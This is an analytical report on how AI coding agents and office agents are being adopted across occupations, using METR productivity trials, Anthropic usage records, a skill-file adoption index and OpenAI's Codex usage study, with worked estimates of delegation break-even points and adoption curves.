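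METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now seemed to take 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers saved 4%, and that range also included no saving. METR thought developers probably were faster with AI by then, but it distrusted its estimates because some developers no longer wanted to take part if it meant working without AI, and many held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI likely helped most with those tasks, so the real saving was probably larger.

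The first trial shows that people can adopt a tool eagerly while it slows them down, because they judge its value by how the work feels. The speed of adoption in another sector is therefore weak evidence of whether AI helps there. The second trial shows that a tool's effects become harder to measure once its use is normal, so a clean trial of agents in accounting or claims handling will be easier to run now, while enough people there still work without them.

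### From a score to a decision to delegate

METR lists several reasons why a long time horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a job. The human times come from people new to the task, like freelancers in their first week, not from employees who know the business. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results fell substantially when people judged the whole work instead of running automatic tests. Brand and Burnham expect that agents with near-perfect scores on the professional benchmarks would change jobs the way coding agents changed programming, with workers spending less time doing tasks and more time delegating and checking.

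Tests also become less useful to forecasters once models reach the maximum score, because a model that is just good enough to reach it scores the same as one that is far better. Sarma and colleagues observe that models often reach this ceiling on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described METR's expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated".

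When delegation is close to breaking even, a small difference in agents' ability can determine whether a sector uses them at all. Suppose an office task is worth 100, checking it costs 30 and catches 60% of errors, and each uncaught error costs 1,000. The delegation formula then gives a gain of 500p − 430, where p is the agent's success rate. The firm breaks even at a success rate of 86%, gains an average of 10 per task at 88%, and loses an average of 10 at 84%.

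Small differences in reliability per step become larger over long tasks. If a task has twelve steps that must all go right, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time in one sector and 98% in another will complete the whole task 89% of the time in the first and 78% in the second. With the same values as before, the first sector gains about 13 on each task and the second loses about 38, even though a benchmark of single steps would show them one point apart.

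By the same arithmetic, large gains in ability can have little effect on adoption. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold, but most clients would still hire the freelancer. On another task, a later rise from 84% to 88% might persuade a whole sector to switch to agents within months. Forecasters who plot scores over time should therefore also estimate the break-even point.

Average scores can also make agents look less useful than they are. METR found that GPT-5, with a time horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A firm that can tell in advance which tasks the agent always completes can safely delegate them, even though the overall success rate is 50%. Programmers quickly learn which tasks these are from their tests. In fields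 where mistakes appear months later, such as tax or contract work, people take longer to learn this, and they may keep granting agents less autonomy than the models could handle, as programmers already do.

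## Where agents are used now: evidence from usage records

Unlike benchmarks, AI companies' usage records show which work people delegate to AI and how closely they supervise it. Much of the published data comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude in finished products such as Claude Code and through an API that lets other companies build the model into their own software.

### Half of a million tool calls

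In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API and had Claude label each by field. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent.

Anthropic counted tool calls because customers' agents send requests one at a time, and it can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same task. It can follow complete sessions only in its own products. The study therefore uses API data to examine where agents work, and mostly Claude Code data to examine how people supervise them. People use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming.

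Counting calls gives extra weight to work with many steps. An agent fixing a bug may read a dozen files, edit several and run the tests repeatedly, while one answering a question about a refund may look up one order and send one message. If a coding task takes 40 calls and any other task takes 4, a sample of 1,000 calls split evenly between the two would cover about 12 coding tasks and 125 others. Coding would account for half the calls but only about 9% of the tasks. More generally, if coding has half the calls and its tasks take r times as many calls as other tasks, its share of the tasks is 1/(1 + r), or a third when r is 2. Anthropic couldn't measure r because that would require grouping calls into tasks.

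Counting tasks equally can understate how much agents do in software, because a bug fix might replace an afternoon's work and an answer about a refund only two minutes. Shares of calls are better for measuring the volume of agent activity, while shares of tasks are better for measuring how widely people have started to use agents.

The mix of uses is very different in another product, Claude Cowork. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) classifies 1.2 million sessions from more than 600,000 organisations, sampled over three weeks in May. Business operations, such as reconciling spreadsheets or merging scattered updates into one report, made up 33.4% of sessions, and drafting text and slides made up 16.4%. Software development made up 8.7%, and running software systems another 7%.

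Cowork's small share of coding is consistent with the tool-call figure, because developers who want code usually turn to Claude Code. Each product attracts its own kind of work, so neither figure gives software's share of all agent use. The two figures can't be combined either, because Anthropic capped the number of Cowork sessions it sampled per hour, so the sample shows each category's share but not the total volume. The categories also can't be used to rank industries, since finance, HR and marketing have no category of their own and fall largely under business operations. Customer support made up only 0.8% of sessions, but a company that automates its support desk probably does so through the API.

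The Cowork data suggest that agents enter other professions differently from how they entered software. Developers use Claude Code for the central part of their job, whereas about half of Cowork sessions go to supporting tasks. A lawyer might have Cowork format and file documents while still doing the legal reasoning. Agent use in a sector could therefore keep growing for some time without agents taking on the sector's core work.

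The labels on the tool calls are another weakness. Claude assigned them, and the researchers could check them only against internal data because privacy rules kept them from reading customers' data. A field label also doesn't identify an industry. If an insurer's agent writes a database query to find overdue claims, the call may be labeled software engineering, which would make insurance seem further behind in using agents than it is.

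All these figures come from one provider, Anthropic. If programmers prefer Claude more strongly than accountants do, software's share of agent use in general is smaller than these figures suggest. OpenAI's records of Codex can't show whether this is so, because Codex also began as a developers' tool. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) also notes that Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary, to draw users and investors. That interest probably didn't inflate software's share, since a more even spread across the economy would look more impressive.

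### Approving, watching and interrupting

A turn in Claude Code starts with a user's instruction and ends when Claude finishes, Claude asks a question or the user interrupts. In early 2026 the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and it had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The longest one in a thousand turns grew to over 45 minutes, while nearly every percentile below the 99th hardly changed. These longest turns may show how the boldest users will work in the future.

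People with around 750 sessions let Claude run without any approvals about twice as often as newcomers do. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. New users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action before it happens, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

These figures don't show how much any one person's behavior changes. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and some may have trusted it from the start. Claude Code also asks for approval of every action by default, so part of the rise may reflect people finding the setting that turns this off. Anthropic adds that the move from approving each action to watching the agent work may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

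On the most complex tasks, Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 12% it needed a password or other access. Users' most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or correct a mistake. Better preparation, such as providing access and context in advance, could prevent some of these pauses without any change to the model.

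The API is used in more fields, but its records contain less information about supervision. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of tool calls, ranging from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. But a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic can't see.

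Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, which fits the explanation that people first use agents where they can undo mistakes. Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. The groups below are extreme cases, taken from Anthropic's lists of the highest-scoring groups on either measure.

| What the agent was doing | Risk | Autonomy |
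|---|---|---|
| Checking that computer systems are running normally | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Watching email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Installing fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |

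Agents already act quite independently on low-stakes office tasks, but mostly follow explicit instructions when they handle medical records or chemicals. If this holds more widely, autonomy will spread to low-risk tasks in many sectors before it reaches the riskier tasks in any of them. However, some of the tool calls in the usage records may have been simulations. For example, Anthropic could not tell whether the recorded cryptocurrency trades were real.

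### How large is the deployment overhang?

The deployment overhang is the gap between the autonomy models could handle and the autonomy people grant them. If it is large, agents could gain autonomy in a sector as users learn to trust them, even without better models. Anthropic's evidence for the overhang is suggestive, but each part of it has another plausible explanation.

The longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic reasons that if ability alone determined autonomy, turns should have lengthened suddenly after each release. But users don't all switch to a new model on the same day, so gradual adoption of better models could also produce a smooth rise.

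Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models also improved over those months, so staff may have been giving Claude Code more autonomy as its ability rose, rather than catching up with ability it already had.

The comparison between the longest turns (about 42 minutes) and METR's 50% time horizon (then nearly five hours) is the hardest evidence to interpret, because it depends on how fast the agent works. In 42 minutes, an agent working ten times as fast as a person would do seven hours of human work, more than METR's estimate, while one working three times as fast would do about two hours, well below it.

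A model's 50% time horizon is also a poor guide to how much autonomy is sensible. If success falls with task length as steeply as METR typically finds, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours succeeds 95% of the time only on tasks that take people about ten minutes. A user who checks Claude's work every few minutes may be granting about as much autonomy as its reliability justifies. Part of the apparent overhang would then come from the models' limited reliability, and more trust from users would not close it.

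Differences between new and experienced users are better evidence of an overhang, because both groups have access to the same models, yet experienced users approve everything automatically twice as often. Either new users are too cautious or experienced users are not cautious enough, unless experience makes people better at directing an agent. METR's 50% time horizon has since grown about eightfold, and the February data can't show whether users' trust has grown with it.

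Later data from Anthropic's own workforce suggest that staff attention is now the tighter limit. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person.

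A company whose staff don't have enough attention to supervise all their agents can give the agents less work or check less of what they do. Anthropic's staff are building tools to monitor many agents at once, so that each check takes less attention but is less thorough. As agents spread, Anthropic also closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts, so the gains extended beyond engineering. Because Anthropic has rebuilt its work around Claude and its staff understand the tool unusually well, its experience is better evidence of which bottleneck comes next than of when other firms will reach it.

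### Coding's share over time

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports that sort samples of Claude use by the tasks in the O\*NET database. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, January 2026) uses data from November 2025 and *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) uses data from February 2026, so together they show how the mix of tasks has changed. Claude.ai is the chat website, and "computer tasks" below means O\*NET's computer and mathematical category, most of which is coding.

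| Data from | Computer tasks, Claude.ai | Computer tasks, API | Ten commonest tasks, Claude.ai | Ten commonest tasks, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | – | 44% | 23% | 28% |
| November 2025 | 34% | 46% | 24% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 35% | – | 19% | 33% |

The category had peaked at 40% on Claude.ai in March 2025. Usage became more concentrated on the API, which companies use to automate work, and less concentrated on Claude.ai. This is partly because programmers moved from chatting on the website to using Claude Code, whose requests go through the API. Claude Code also splits each job into many small requests, and the Index labels each request as a separate task. The API share is therefore biased towards long jobs, as is the count of tool calls.

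Use can grow a lot while its share of traffic stays steady. If total API traffic had doubled between August and November, computer tasks would have grown by a factor of about 2.1 and everything else by about 1.9. The shares are therefore consistent with agents spreading quickly outside software, provided that use in software grew quickly too. They are inconsistent only with the rest of the economy catching up with software in those months.

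Office and administrative work rose from 10% to 13% of API traffic between August and November. Because most API use is automated, Anthropic read this as a sign that businesses were handing over routine work such as email management, document processing and scheduling. Sales outreach, including researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, at least doubled its share in the three months to February, as did monitoring markets and proposing trades, though both probably started from a small base. The reversibility explanation for software's lead fits sales emails, which have a draft stage, better than it fits trading.

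The range of work people use Claude for is widening more slowly. By November, about 49% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks appear in Claude's usage records, and the figure barely changed by February. Almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one.

The Index also shows how much forecasts from a short data series can change. In January, Anthropic estimated that US states would reach equal Claude use per person in two to five years. Its model assumes that the gap between a state and the average, measured in logarithms, shrinks by the same factor β each quarter. With β estimated at about 0.77, the gap halves in ln(0.5)/ln(0.77) = 2.7 quarters, or about eight months. After one more quarter of data, the estimated time to equal use rose to five to nine years. Forecasts of when law or medicine will catch up with coding deserve at least as much doubt if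 they are based on a few months of agent data.

Autonomy in chat has not risen steadily. Between January and August 2025, the share of Claude.ai conversations in which people gave an instruction and left Claude to complete it rose from 27% to 39%, but by November it had fallen to 32%. People who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newer users to delegate like this and more likely to work through several versions with it. Their success rates were 3 to 5 percentage points higher, depending on what the comparison holds constant. More experienced users therefore delegate more in Claude Code but collaborate more in chat, so it is risky to assume that practice will produce autonomy in every sector.

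Anthropic's June edition suggests that the product itself is part of the explanation. Claude rated its own autonomy in each session from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. People who wanted a blog post typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times in chat or Cowork, but sent one prompt in Claude Code. The autonomy gap shrank to 0.26 points when both groups used the same model, Sonnet.

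The data can't show whether the product causes this difference, because someone who already wants to hand over an entire blog post is more likely to open Claude Code. If the product does cause it, a company could raise autonomy in marketing or accounting by giving staff a tool designed to take on whole assignments.

### Other professions with a coding agent

Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude could infer the person's occupation from files, documents and vocabulary in about 70% of sessions. The largest groups after software were business and finance, arts and media, management, and science.

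People outside software occupations did nearly as well as programmers. Across all sessions, 30% of those run by software workers ended in verified success (success backed by hard evidence), compared with 26% for everyone else. In sessions that produced code, 89% of software workers' sessions and 88% of other people's at least partly succeeded. Each of the ten largest occupational groups had a verified success rate within seven percentage points of software workers' rate, and managers' rate was slightly higher. Managers may direct agents well, but they may also be more likely to tell Claude when they have what they wanted, which the measure counts as evidence.

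The gap between software workers and others stayed the same over the seven months, though both groups improved. Lacking programming skill therefore seems to be only a small obstacle to using a coding agent. This supports the view that agents can spread widely because code is a general tool, but it is little evidence about people who didn't already want to try one.

Knowledge of the task matters more when a session goes wrong. When sessions ran into trouble, such as errors or repeated attempts, 4% of novices' sessions still reached verified success, compared with 15% of experts' sessions. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. If a sector's first users don't know how to specify the work, the sector may therefore look unsuited to agents when it mainly lacks experienced users.

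Work in Claude Code also became more ambitious. The share of sessions spent operating software, such as deploying programs and running data pipelines, grew from 14% to 21%. Anthropic estimated what each session's task would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. Users still keep a good deal of control. Claude takes about 8 actions per turn when the user makes most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude makes most of the decisions about what to do.

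The study excludes sessions that programs start without a person present, so it misses some of the most autonomous use. Anthropic says these sessions are a substantial share of activity. Users' average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code counts the time the agent was running, whether or not anyone was at the keyboard.

### Skill files and the four layers of exposure

Usage records from AI companies show what people did with an agent once, but not whether they rely on it. *Who Delegates to AI?*, by Hyeongjae Lee, Jihyang Cheon and Lanu Kim, instead uses skill files, which hold reusable instructions for agents, as evidence of delegation. Writing one takes effort and so shows more commitment than typing a prompt.

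The researchers started with 3.8 million skill files from public GitHub projects, collected in July 2026, and could retrieve the contents of about half. They removed duplicates, files unrelated to work, and files with no instructions or with very short or non-English descriptions, which left 887,568 files. A language model converted each file's description and each of 17,951 O\*NET task statements into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A task's score is its average similarity to all the remaining skill files, and an occupation's Agentic Adoption Index is the average score of its tasks, weighted by their importance.

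Because the index averages similarity over every skill file, it favours occupations whose tasks sound like a typical file, and it can miss a small field with excellent agents. For example, if ten of 1,000 files closely match a payroll task, with a similarity of 0.8, and the rest have a similarity of 0.05, the task scores about 0.06. A vaguely worded management task with a similarity of 0.12 to every file scores twice as much, even if nobody has built an agent for it. This may be why industrial production managers, at 0.171, rank just above database administrators, at 0.170. Computer programmers rank first, at 0.191, and oral surgeons last, at 0.041.

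The researchers place the index in a scheme of four layers of exposure, each roughly contained in the one before.

| Layer | What it asks | Measure used for comparison | Rank correlation with the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What could AI do? | RL Feasibility Index | 0.56 |
| Availability | What could usable software built on AI do? | Ratings of whether a language model with added software could halve a task's time | 0.47 |
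| Observed use | What do people use AI for? | Share of tasks seen in Claude's records | 0.26 |
| Delegation | What have people set up agents to do? | The index itself | – |

Forecasters can go wrong by treating the share of tasks AI could help with as a measure of how much it is used. Anthropic estimates that language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones, based on a slightly different form of the exposure ratings behind the availability measure. Those figures would suggest almost equal adoption in the two fields, but in the API records for November 2025, computer tasks made up 46% of traffic and office tasks 13%.

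Delegation is supposed to be a subset of observed use, so its weak correlation with use is odd. The researchers argue that prompting takes so little effort that people will try AI on anything, whereas they write skill files only for tasks that agents can reliably do. The correlation may also be weak for a simpler reason, because the median occupation scores 0.00 on the Claude measure, which can therefore hardly rank the lower half of occupations.

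The index also bears little relation to Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known forecast of each occupation's risk of computerisation, which predates language models. The occupations they rated as high-risk and those in the upper half of the index overlap by 0.33 on a scale where 1 means identical groups, the same overlap as expected between two unrelated groups that each contain half of all occupations. Frey and Osborne expected routine work to be computerised first, and their forecast seems to be no help in predicting where people build agents.

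### Highly paid graduates, and who is missing

Availability alone accounts for 44% of the variation in the index between occupations, but it doesn't explain the pattern among the best-paid graduates. In the researchers' fullest model, doubling an occupation's pay is associated with a rise of about 0.025 in the index if the job requires a bachelor's degree, and a fall of about 0.013 if it requires a master's degree or more. These differences are noticeable because the index ranges only from 0.04 to 0.19. The pattern also appeared in a separate collection of about 53,000 skills from the marketplace of Manus, another agent product.

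The researchers propose a test of whether these professionals are unable to write their work down or unwilling to. If the gap narrows as agents improve, the work was hard to specify, and if it persists, professionals are choosing to hold back. The answer affects forecasts for law and medicine, because better models would speed up adoption only if the work was hard to specify.

Manual work may account for some of the gap. Oral surgeons, podiatrists, dentists, prosthodontists and dermatologists, who work with their hands, are among the twenty lowest-scoring occupations. The model controls for whether AI tools can speed up an occupation's tasks, but this may not fully capture the difference between an oral surgeon's work and a lawyer's. Comparing only desk-based professions would test reluctance better.

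GitHub's public files also leave out most working people. The 3.8 million files came from 195,841 accounts, owned mostly by technical people who adopted agents early. A skill file doesn't show what its author does for a living, so a programmer who writes instructions for reviewing contracts raises the score of legal occupations even if no lawyer has used an agent. Some people post files to demonstrate what agents can do, so a public file doesn't prove that anyone relies on it. The language filter alone removed about 158,000 files, so the index is weak evidence about work in countries where people write instructions in other languages.

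The index also leaves out people who delegate work privately. A hospital that writes instructions for an agent to schedule operating rooms, or a bank that writes them for checking loan files, has good reasons to keep those instructions on its own systems. Health care and finance could therefore look like late adopters in the index even after delegating a good deal of work, while software would look early because sharing such instructions is normal there.

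## How agent use spread between job functions: the Codex study

Johnston and colleagues tracked the use of Codex, an agent OpenAI built for programmers, over a period in which lawyers, recruiters and salespeople also took it up. Tracking use over time can show whether agents spread from programmers to their colleagues and how long that takes, which figures for a single month can't. OpenAI was studying its own product. Four of the six authors work for the company, and the other two, both business school professors, were its paid contractors.

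### Three groups and one measure

The study compares individual users (on free or paid personal accounts), organisational users (on Business or Enterprise plans) and OpenAI's own workers. For each group, Johnston and colleagues calculated what share of the output tokens (units of generated text) from Codex and ChatGPT over 28 days came from Codex.

| June 2026 | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
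|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's share of all output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Active users who used Codex in 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Codex users who used a skill in a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

OpenAI's staff generate about 500 tokens in Codex for every token in ChatGPT, compared with fewer than two for staff at other organisations. Nearly 29% of OpenAI's staff had five or more agents running at once at some point during the week, while most outside users gave one agent a single task and waited for it to finish.

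The measure covers only OpenAI's products, so an engineer who discusses designs with ChatGPT and writes code with Claude Code counts as using no agent. The comparison probably makes outside engineers look further behind OpenAI's staff than they are, because OpenAI's staff have little reason to use a competitor's agent. This undercount affects lawyers less, since they are less likely to have a rival coding agent, so the gap between engineers and lawyers at outside firms may be wider than the study shows.

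### Average users and total output

At outside organisations, engineers produced an average of 26.8% of their tokens in Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of all engineers' tokens combined. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. The combined share is higher because the average counts each person equally, and people who use Codex generate far more tokens than people who don't.

In a hypothetical group of 100 engineers, each generates 10,000 tokens a month in ChatGPT, and 28 of them also generate 270,000 tokens each in Codex. Codex accounts for 96% of the tokens of each of those 28 engineers and none of the other 72 engineers' tokens, so the average share across all 100 is 27%. But Codex produces 88% of the group's total tokens (7.56 million of 8.56 million). The 27% and 88% are close to the real figures.

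The same calculation for 100 legal staff gives two Codex users, with about 107,000 tokens each. On these assumptions, engineers are 14 times as likely as lawyers to use Codex, but an engineer who uses it generates only two and a half times as many tokens as a lawyer who does. Legal departments would lag mainly because few people have started using Codex, not because those who have find little use for it. Johnston and colleagues give the same reason for the low averages.

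The job titles used for these figures come from a subset of firms with good records of who does what, and a language model sorted the titles into functions. These firms may be better prepared for agents than most, so the averages could be too high for a typical employer.

### The order inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff were slow to switch to Codex at first. About 40% used it in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* (2026), but the average worker generated less than 10% of their tokens with it.

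Engineers at OpenAI moved to Codex before staff in other functions, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). The average engineer produced more than half of their tokens in Codex by December 2025 and more than 90% by March 2026. In functions such as legal and recruiting, the average share was close to zero in January, rose to about 20% by early April, and reached 75% within another month. By June it was more than 85%.

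A recruiter who generates 10,000 tokens a month in ChatGPT reaches a 75% Codex share after giving Codex a single job that produces 30,000. That job may be much less than three-quarters of the recruiter's work. Because a few delegated tasks can account for most of a person's tokens, the curve for legal staff partly reflects how many of them had started to delegate anything substantial.

Token counts are an even weaker guide to results. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median OpenAI employee's token output rose 13-fold in legal, 27-fold in engineering, 32-fold in customer support and 56-fold in research. The Next Web objects that tokens measure what goes into the work, not its value, and that the study has no data on whether quality improved or jobs finished sooner. In an example from outside OpenAI, reported in Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*, Stanford professor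 Andrew Hall had Claude Code update an old paper on voting by mail, then hired a graduate student to check it. The agent gathered new data, ran the analysis and drafted the paper, but it missed some data and coded some incorrectly.

### Why legal and recruiting switched so fast

Late adopters may catch up faster because the tools have improved and early adopters can teach them. By April, OpenAI's lawyers had a better Codex than the engineers had started with, and colleagues who could show them how to use it. If the same is true across sectors, one far behind software could catch up quickly once it starts using agents. Hybrid corn is evidence against this, since states that started planting it later usually switched more slowly.

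A logistic curve gives a rough comparison of how fast agent use spread in each job function. If the ceiling is 100%, the slope b is the change in ln(P/(1 − P)) per month, where P is the share. The study describes the starting share in legal and recruiting only as close to zero, so the table uses an assumed value of 2%.

| Group | Change in average Codex share | Time taken | Slope per month |
|---|---|---|---|
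| OpenAI engineers | 50% to 90% | 2–3 months | 0.7–1.1 |
| OpenAI legal and recruiting, before April | 2% to 20% | about 3 months | 0.8 |
| OpenAI legal and recruiting, from early April | 20% to 75% | 1 month | 2.5 |
| Engineers at other organisations | 5% to 27% | 5 months | 0.35 |

For three months, agent use in the later functions rose about as fast as it did among engineers, and then it suddenly rose about three times as fast. If the groundwork of early adopters had been the main cause, use in the later functions should probably have risen faster from the start. The jump in April suggests that something changed then for everyone at once. But enthusiasm can also spread suddenly through an office once enough people share it, and these rates come from a few rounded figures.

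Management pressure is a plausible cause of the switch, which coincided with a company-wide effort to use Codex, with training sessions and regular feedback. OpenAI also sets no limit on how much AI its staff use. Johnston and colleagues mention the campaign but don't try to separate its effect from that of better tools. The Next Web overlooks this mention when it criticises the paper for not addressing whether OpenAI encourages its employees to use Codex. Companies can push up token use. In April, Meta introduced an internal leaderboard that tracks it by team, which rewards people for using an agent whether or not the job needs one.

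If the campaign caused the jump, other firms could run one too, and the order in which functions adopt agents would depend partly on which departments managers chose to train. But OpenAI is an unusual place to run such a campaign, because its employees know the models well, its management supports their use, and much of its work is close to the systems it is building. A recruiter there who needs help can presumably ask someone who helped make the product.

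Engineers provide the best evidence that OpenAI is unrepresentative. Engineers at other organisations could also use Codex, and it suits their work as well as any, but their Codex share rose only a third to half as fast as at OpenAI. If even engineering, the leading function, moves that much more slowly elsewhere, the one-month switch in OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams is a poor guide to the pace at an ordinary firm. Rival agents may explain some of the difference, but probably not in legal departments, where the average user outside OpenAI still had a Codex share of 1.9% in June.

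Better tools alone can't explain why OpenAI's lawyers switched, because outside lawyers could use Codex too. The campaign and the unusual workplace together explain the April jump better than a general tendency for late adopters to move faster. Outside firms may also lack the usable records and review procedures that agents depend on.

The evidence is stronger for the order in which job functions adopted agents than for the pace. Technical staff came first at OpenAI and also lead at other organisations, where the average data analyst, at 15.2%, falls between the average engineer and the average lawyer. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI in late 2025 looked much as its customers did in mid-2026. But the order might partly reflect the product, since OpenAI designed Codex for programmers and first released it as a command-line tool, which few lawyers would have tried.

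### Growth of 137 and 189 times

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold among individuals, 189-fold at outside organisations and 12-fold at OpenAI. Nearly all of OpenAI's non-developers now use Codex, so about 8% did at the start, ignoring any change in the size of the workforce. The other groups could grow far more because they began with almost no users. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* puts the share of organisational users on Codex in August 2025 at just above zero.

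The study sets every group's count to 1 in August 2025 and doesn't publish the actual numbers. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users in early June, about 20% of them knowledge workers, or about a million people. Dividing that by the 137-fold growth gives roughly 7,300 worldwide in August 2025. The growth figures come from a 3% sample of users, which would have included about 220 of them. This estimate is crude, because the study counts users over 28 days rather than one week and includes people who use Codex for hobbies or personal finance among non-developers, but the starting group was probably small.

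The way users were classified may also have inflated the growth. Johnston and colleagues classified people by what they asked Codex to do in the 30 days before 11 June 2026, then traced the same groups back to August. Someone who tried Codex for a legal memo in September and gave up would have no recent requests to classify. If such people are missing, the early counts are too low and the growth looks larger than it was. The method also treats a programmer who now mainly asks Codex for reports as having been a non-developer all along.

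During the same period, OpenAI launched a desktop app in February 2026 and opened Codex to people on its free and cheapest plans. Some of the growth among non-developers must therefore be a one-time effect of easier access.

Even accurate growth multiples don't show that one group is catching up with another. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the proportional growth rate is b × (1 − P), where P is the share of the group using agents and b is a constant. A group that has barely started therefore always grows faster in proportional terms than one halfway up the same curve. Suppose 8% of a firm's engineers and 0.05% of its lawyers use an agent. If the engineers' share grows fivefold and the lawyers' share 108-fold, 40% of engineers and 5.4% of lawyers will use it, and the gap between the two groups will have widened from about 8 percentage points to about 35.

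Those two multiples match OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, which reports that since February 2026 the number of staff at enterprise customers using Codex each week grew 108-fold in legal, 41-fold in sales and recruiting, 26-fold in marketing and 5-fold in engineering. It gives no starting numbers either. Together with the average legal user's 1.9% in June, these figures suggest that customers' legal departments had begun to adopt agents quickly from almost nothing, but they can't show whether those departments were closing the gap with engineers.

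### What the newcomers delegate

Much of the agent use in other job functions was still technical work. Software tasks were the most common use of Codex in all three groups in the study. According to OpenAI, coding and operating computer systems or other agents made up nearly 75% of enterprise customers' messages to agents. Coding alone made up almost 60% of designers' messages to agents, and operating computer systems or other agents made up 32% of recruiters' messages. Writing, by contrast, was the most common use of ChatGPT.

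At OpenAI, more than a quarter of business staff's Codex work was engineering and coding. This fits the view that agents spread because code is a general tool. Some of these staff may count as adopters in their field without delegating its core work, like the lawyers who use Claude Code to write scripts.

In June, OpenAI said knowledge workers used Codex mainly to make reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. In the Codex study, sales, marketing and recruiting staff at outside firms were especially likely to use it for such documents. OpenAI attributes slower progress in this kind of work to missing context, goals that are hard to specify and a lack of clear ways to check results.

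Individual users, at least, are also delegating longer jobs. The share who sent Codex at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A language model estimated the hours from a 0.1% sample. The share would also rise if people only sent more requests. If one request in 100 is that long, someone who sends 10 has about a 10% chance of sending at least one, and someone who sends 30 has a 26% chance. The rise therefore combines heavier use with longer requests, and the published shares can't separate the two.

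### Later figures and outside evidence

OpenAI's later counts are much larger but harder to interpret. Codex had 1.6 million users in early March, according to Kahn's *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (2026). In July OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, an agent for general office tasks, and began counting its users together with Codex users. The combined count reached 10 million less than two weeks after the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). By the end of September it had passed 35 million, and ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). This growth is strong evidence that agents have reached many more people since the Codex study ended, but the combined count doesn't measure how many of them are lawyers or recruiters, or how much they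 delegate.

OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) provides the first company-level data after the study, also from OpenAI's own records. In these data, Codex accounted for 64% of enterprise customers' tokens in June, close to the study's figure for organisations.

Use is also becoming more uneven among OpenAI's customers. In June, the top 10% of firms by tokens generated per active user had 8.3 times as many per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. Each week, 19% of active users at the top firms used skills, compared with 3% at typical firms. Since all these firms can buy the same models, differences in how they work must explain much of the gap. This partly supports the view that training and organisation drove the switch at OpenAI. However, OpenAI reselects the top group each month using the same measure it then compares, so the group always includes firms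 with unusually heavy use that month.

Industries rank differently on each measure, so the sector a forecaster would expect to follow software depends on the measure used. Professional, scientific and technical services led in Codex adoption, arts and entertainment led in ChatGPT adoption, and manufacturing used ChatGPT most intensively.

Agents have spread much less evenly across job functions than chat, which Chatterji and colleagues found in use across functions at firms with ChatGPT Enterprise. Many legal departments that use AI therefore probably still use it to draft text and answer questions rather than to carry out whole tasks.

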